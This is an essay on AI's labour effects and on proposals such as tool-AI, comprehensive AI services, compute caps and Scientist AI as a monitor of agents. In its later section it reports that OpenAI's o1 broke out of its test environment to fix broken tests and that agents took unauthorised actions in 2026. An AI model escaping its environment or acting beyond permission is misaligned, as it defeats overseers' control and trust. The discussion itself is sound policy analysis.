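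Other researchers have found little or no effect. In a study published in 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average, and the researchers ruled out anything more than a very small effect on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole American labour market 33 months after the release of ChatGPT and found no clear sign that AI had disrupted the mix of occupations.

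These results don't necessarily contradict the Stanford study. Young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so they could be badly affected without changing the national figures much. The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before capable coding agents were available.

It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. The Stanford researchers allowed for shocks that hit a whole company by comparing workers within the same company. But a company short of money might stop hiring junior programmers first, with or without AI. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because the gap began to open well before early 2025, when METR found that AI was still slowing experienced programmers down. Employers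 might have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the payroll records can't show their reasons.

In the customer-support study, AI helped novices most. That could make novices better value for an employer, but it could also let a company handle the same number of customers with fewer novices.

Freelance markets may respond to AI sooner than permanent employment, since clients can change what they buy between projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that AI creates some work as well as removing it. But both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects doesn't show what happened to freelancers who lost other work.

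### Specialised or general tools?

MASAI is the most convincing of these studies because it was large and randomised, measured a definite saving, and followed the women long enough to check that the saving was safe. No study of a general model has all of these strengths. METR's first trial was randomised but tiny, and it found a loss. The studies by He and Demirer are large and found gains, but the developers in them chose when to use AI. The evidence that a tool saves labour without harming quality is therefore stronger for the specialised tool than for the general models.

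Specialised tools may not have saved more labour in total, because people in many more jobs can use a general model. The MASAI software saves one kind of work for one profession, while programmers, lawyers and teachers can all use the same language model. A general model that saved 3 per cent of the time of a million office workers would free as much labour as a narrow tool that saved 30 per cent of the time of 100,000 specialists. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that about 53 per cent of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch. It also estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That figure doesn't measure labour saved, and much of the value may come from help with unpaid tasks.

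The two kinds of evidence can't be compared directly either. MASAI's 44 per cent is a share of readings, while He and colleagues found a 46 per cent increase in pull requests. Neither figure can be converted into hours without further assumptions. Several of the tools are also hard to classify as narrow or general. The support agents' assistant was a general model adapted for one job, and Claude Code is a general model inside software made for programmers.

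None of these studies measures whether a specialised tool or a general model saves more labour in the same job. The comparisons in medicine and finance scored the systems' answers, not the time people spent getting and checking them. A fair test would randomly assign similar teams, such as hospital departments that write discharge letters, to a specialised tool, a general model or neither. It would count everyone's hours, including those spent on checking and maintenance, and follow the patients to find out whether mistakes in the letters affected them.

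## Could developers build tools and leave general agents unbuilt?

Even if critics are right that tools are a better aim than AGI, that choice may not be available. A company can decide to build only tools, but its competitors may build agents, and its customers may turn the tools into agents. Since 2012 several researchers have proposed ways to get most of the benefits of advanced AI without the risks of general agents, but they disagree about what to give up.

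### Advice without action

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an early case for tools while explaining why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to the institute. The institute's staff expected AGI to be an agent with goals of its own, and wanted to work out how to make those goals safe. Karnofsky thought they had overlooked a simpler option, a tool that works like Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one for the driver to accept or reject. Google Maps isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere, so it has no reason to deceive.

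Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a single step in a program. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then shows a person the action, its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought this was possible with nearly all the software of the time, and that people should picture AGI this way by default too.

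He called his proposed tool a "tool-AGI" and thought it could be extraordinarily useful. Because the tool would be general rather than narrow, his proposal supports critics who object to autonomy but not those who object to generality.

Language models have made the difference between tools and agents easy to see but hard to maintain. A chatbot that writes a command for a person to type is a tool, and adding a short program that runs the command makes it an agent. Even if the developer leaves that program out, a customer can add it. When people told Karnofsky that someone would build agents to get ahead of rivals, he replied that the remedy was security measures to stop them, so his proposal depends on enforcement as well as design.

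### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Translating well may require a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, history and psychology, but using that knowledge for anything else would waste computing power, so training the system for both accuracy and efficiency would discourage other uses.

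The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that build new services. If a hospital needs a task done that no existing system can do, development services can interpret the request, then design, train and test a system for it. In cancer research, separate systems might propose experiments, analyse results and look for faults in each other's plans, while people allocate the money and oversee the trials. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value", since the services together could do whatever an agent could.

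This is still a proposal for general AI. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He argues that we don't need general agents, but he concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services would make a general agent easier to build, and that someone will probably build one unless others prevent it.

Drexler expected developers to create broad abilities by combining focused ones. The chemist's assistant that calls AlphaFold works that way, but companies have also trained single models that translate, draft letters and write code.

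### Machines that make workers more valuable

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the customer-support study, worries more about whether machines replace people than about how general the machines are. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that workers can insist on a share of what they produce as long as they are needed to produce it. If machines replaced them, their income would depend on whoever controls the machines, and they would have little power to change that, which is why he calls it a trap.

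He thinks that copying human abilities also creates less value. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but they would have lived much less well than people do now, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This thought experiment is less persuasive about general systems, because Daedalus's machines could do only a fixed list of jobs, while a machine that could do research might have invented better medical treatments.

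Brynjolfsson argues that three groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a person with a machine than to redesign the business. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He would remove this imbalance and support retraining workers.

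The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made similar recommendations in a 2023 policy paper on "pro-worker AI". They wanted the government to tax employers equally for hiring people and for buying equipment or software, to fund research on AI that complements workers, and to develop enough expertise to judge which products do this. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) gives the example of supporting AI that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil, instead of AI that replaces teachers.

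None of the measures these economists propose would forbid a general agent. Brynjolfsson admits that it can be hard in practice to tell whether a technology will complement workers or replace them, which is partly why he prefers training and broad tax incentives to bans on particular technologies.

### Legal limits on a dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, does want a ban. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he reinterprets the letters AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the worst risks come from systems that have all three to a high degree. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might be autonomous and general but not very capable, and an "oracle" that only answers questions could be general and highly capable but passive. Aguirre would allow all of these, but regulate them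 more the closer they come to having all three properties.

He proposes several legal measures:

- **Caps on computation.** Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second.
- **Strict liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if the developers had been careful. They could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe.
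- **Licences.** The most capable systems would need guarantees of safety and control before anyone developed them.

Only a few companies make the necessary chips, and Aguirre thinks security features in the chips could help enforce the caps. He also thinks the United States and China, at least, would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, then make an agreement both could verify.

The training cap is a hundred times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and in March 2025 Aguirre believed that no existing model had exceeded it. The cap would become less effective as developers learned to do more with the same computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If other models improved at that rate, developers could get about a hundred times as much out of the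 same computation after five years. He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap, or that it might eventually become irrelevant.

In a footnote, Aguirre raises a more serious problem with the exemption for passive systems. Improving any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A developer could honestly claim the exemption for an oracle that a customer then turned into an agent in an afternoon. Some narrow systems would also need strict rules. Aguirre's example is an expert virology system, which capability thresholds are meant to catch.

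### A system that only explains

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed another kind of non-agent, called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer.

Developers usually train chatbots to imitate text and then to produce answers that people approve of. They would instead train Scientist AI to estimate what is true. If it read "this drug is harmless" on a website, it would treat the sentence as something a person had written, perhaps because the drug was harmless or because the person was selling it. If someone asked whether the drug damages the liver, Scientist AI would give a probability, and it would have no goal that its answer could advance.

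Like Karnofsky's tool, this system would be general. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using it to supervise agents. Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm from each action an agent proposed, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. This could make agents safer, but here they are assuming people will build agents.

### Why competition favours agents

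The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will choose agents even if tools are safer, partly for economic reasons. Customers usually want a result, such as arriving at their destination, more than advice about the route. Requiring a person to approve decisions also slows the work. By Amdahl's law, if a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's decision time, better software can at most double its speed.

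The overseer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of computers. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

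The other part of the argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to use. Suppose a system has to find an alloy's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten tests will locate the melting point to within one degree. If someone gives it results for random temperatures, it will need about 2,000 of them on average to do as well.

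AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that those games didn't include.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act.

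Gwern's argument about intelligence proves less than it seems to, because he counts almost any choice as an action. He includes attention, the mechanism that language models use to give some parts of a text more weight than others, and nobody who favours tools wants to ban that. A developer can also let a system choose its own data during training and then sell a version that only gives advice. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer, and the finished program could have only recommended moves to a human player. Drexler likewise separates developing a system from using it. But some jobs require a system to act as it works. A program that can run its own code and read the error messages will usually write better software than one that can't.

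The proof compares what the systems can do, but not the harm their mistakes could cause. A hospital might sensibly prefer a slightly less capable tool to an agent that occasionally deletes patients' records. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

The economic argument is stronger, although it depends on how often a person has to step in. Suppose a job has 100 steps. The software needs 5 seconds for each, and a person needs 30 seconds to approve one.

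| Arrangement | Time for the job |
|---|---|
| The agent works alone | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| A person approves every step | 58 minutes 20 seconds |
| A person approves the five most important steps | 10 minutes 50 seconds |

Approving every step makes the job take seven times as long, which few businesses would tolerate if their competitors didn't do it. Approving five steps adds only 30 per cent to the time. Drexler likewise expects people to hand over rapid decisions, as in missile defence, but to keep control of strategy, where they have time to choose among the options that AI suggests. It is hard to know beforehand which steps are important, because an agent that finds an unexpected way to do a job may do the most damage at a step nobody thought to check.

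### Agents in 2025 and 2026

So far, events have mostly gone as Gwern predicted. *Obsolete* reports that when a leading test of computer use came out in April 2024, the best agent scored 12 per cent and people scored 72 per cent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported 72.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also adapted its programming agent, Claude Code, into Cowork, an agent for people who aren't programmers. Users clearly wanted such systems, which is partly why METR had trouble recruiting programmers for its second trial.

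*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees that companies are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. It also makes the stronger claim that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more agentic, whether or not the developer intends this. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One case doesn't establish a general tendency, but it suggests that a company that plans to build a tool can't be sure of getting one.

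After agents took unauthorised actions in 2026, developers paused some of their work on the most capable systems and placed tighter limits on what agents could do. Companies therefore gave up some speed for safety despite competition, but they restricted agents rather than replacing them with tools.

A single company could still decide to sell only tools, and might do well with customers who can't tolerate an agent's mistakes. But for every company to do so, governments would have to stop those that wanted to build agents, as Aguirre recognised. Companies have also already built some agents, so the remaining decision is how general and capable to let them become.

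### What would happen to a translator?

Limiting AI to tools would not necessarily protect workers. A labour-saving machine reduces the human time needed for a given amount of output, and whether that is good for workers depends on what happens to their jobs and pay. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service, but even a tool that narrow could put people out of work.

Suppose an agency employs ten translators, who each translate 2,500 words a day. The agency then buys translation software, and each translator can correct 7,500 words of machine output a day. If clients still send 25,000 words a day, the agency needs only four translators. If it halves its price and clients send twice as much, it needs seven. All ten keep their jobs only if demand triples. Demand does sometimes grow enough to preserve jobs. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines made pilots far more productive,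 yet people flew so much more that airlines employed more pilots than before.

Suppose the agency buys a general assistant instead. The translators use it to learn enough engineering and foreign law to adapt whole safety manuals for another country, work the agency used to turn down as too difficult. Clients pay more for this work, and they want a person to be responsible for it. But clients can also buy the same assistant and use it to translate their own leaflets.

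| | Replaces translators | Makes translators more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool | Software translates and four people correct it | A search tool finds how a client's earlier contracts translated a phrase |
| General assistant | Clients stop using the agency | Translators take on work that was too technical for them |

The range of tasks a system can do is a poor guide to whether it will help the people who now do them. The rest of the job matters too, as it has for radiologists, who by Brynjolfsson's count have 26 tasks besides reading mammograms. In 2018, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. General models have improved greatly since then, so the finding is less reassuring now.

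A rule that allowed only narrow tools would still allow the software that put six translators out of work, so critics who oppose AGI to protect workers would also need something like the pro-worker programme.

### Which systems are too general?

Anyone who wants to limit AI to tools has to say which systems are not allowed. Karnofsky and Bengio object to autonomy, so they would need a definition of an agent. Critics who want AI to stay narrow need a way to decide when a system is too general, so they still need the concept of generality they wanted to do without.

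Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems would be hard to apply. Suppose a company claims it for an AI system that it sells to lawyers. The company adapted the system from a general model, and it can still write malicious software if someone phrases the request cleverly. A court would have to test the system on tasks unrelated to law and decide how many it could pass and still count as narrow. Aguirre doubts that everyone will ever agree on whether AGI exists, and he sensibly makes the developer prove that a system is safe or limited, but somebody still has to judge that proof.

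This doesn't require a definition of AGI. A graded measure of generality would be enough, or a legal threshold like the "significant generality" in the EU's AI Act. But the critics' own policy would be unworkable if generality meant nothing.

Some writers have proposed alternatives to the term AGI, but most would be little help to the court. In 2016, Karnofsky used "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is useful to a charity deciding which problems to fund. But it defines AI by its effects, so nobody can apply it to a system before its release, and a collection of narrow tools could qualify.

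Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In a 2024 essay, he described a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee does, and can work by itself for days or weeks. This description covers both generality and autonomy, and testers could check much of it. But he also included the resources to run millions of copies, which depend on the owner's data centres. A system could fall well short of his standard and still be far more general than the critics want.

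Garrison Lovely's book Obsolete describes an "Obsoleting Machine", which would have to do a whole job and stay with a team indefinitely. He compares present models to a consultant who can be hired only once, because each does a limited amount of work before a fresh one has to take over and read up on the project. The term is useful because it names what many workers fear, and an employer could observe whether a machine met the description. As a legal limit, however, it would take effect too late. Lovely stresses that automating 99.9 per cent of a process can be very different from automating all of it, because people are still needed for the rest. Even so, a company with 1,000 people in the same job might then need only one of them.

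In TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*, Huang calls AGI milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and proposes the simpler test of whether AI is doing productive, useful work and making money. A spreadsheet program passes that test, and the article includes the objection that scams are profitable too.

"Powerful AI" comes closest to what the court needs, because Amodei at least says what the system can do. The court would be better able to decide whether the lawyers' system was too general if it had a list of varied tasks and a pass mark, much like the ten-domain definition of AGI but with a lower threshold.
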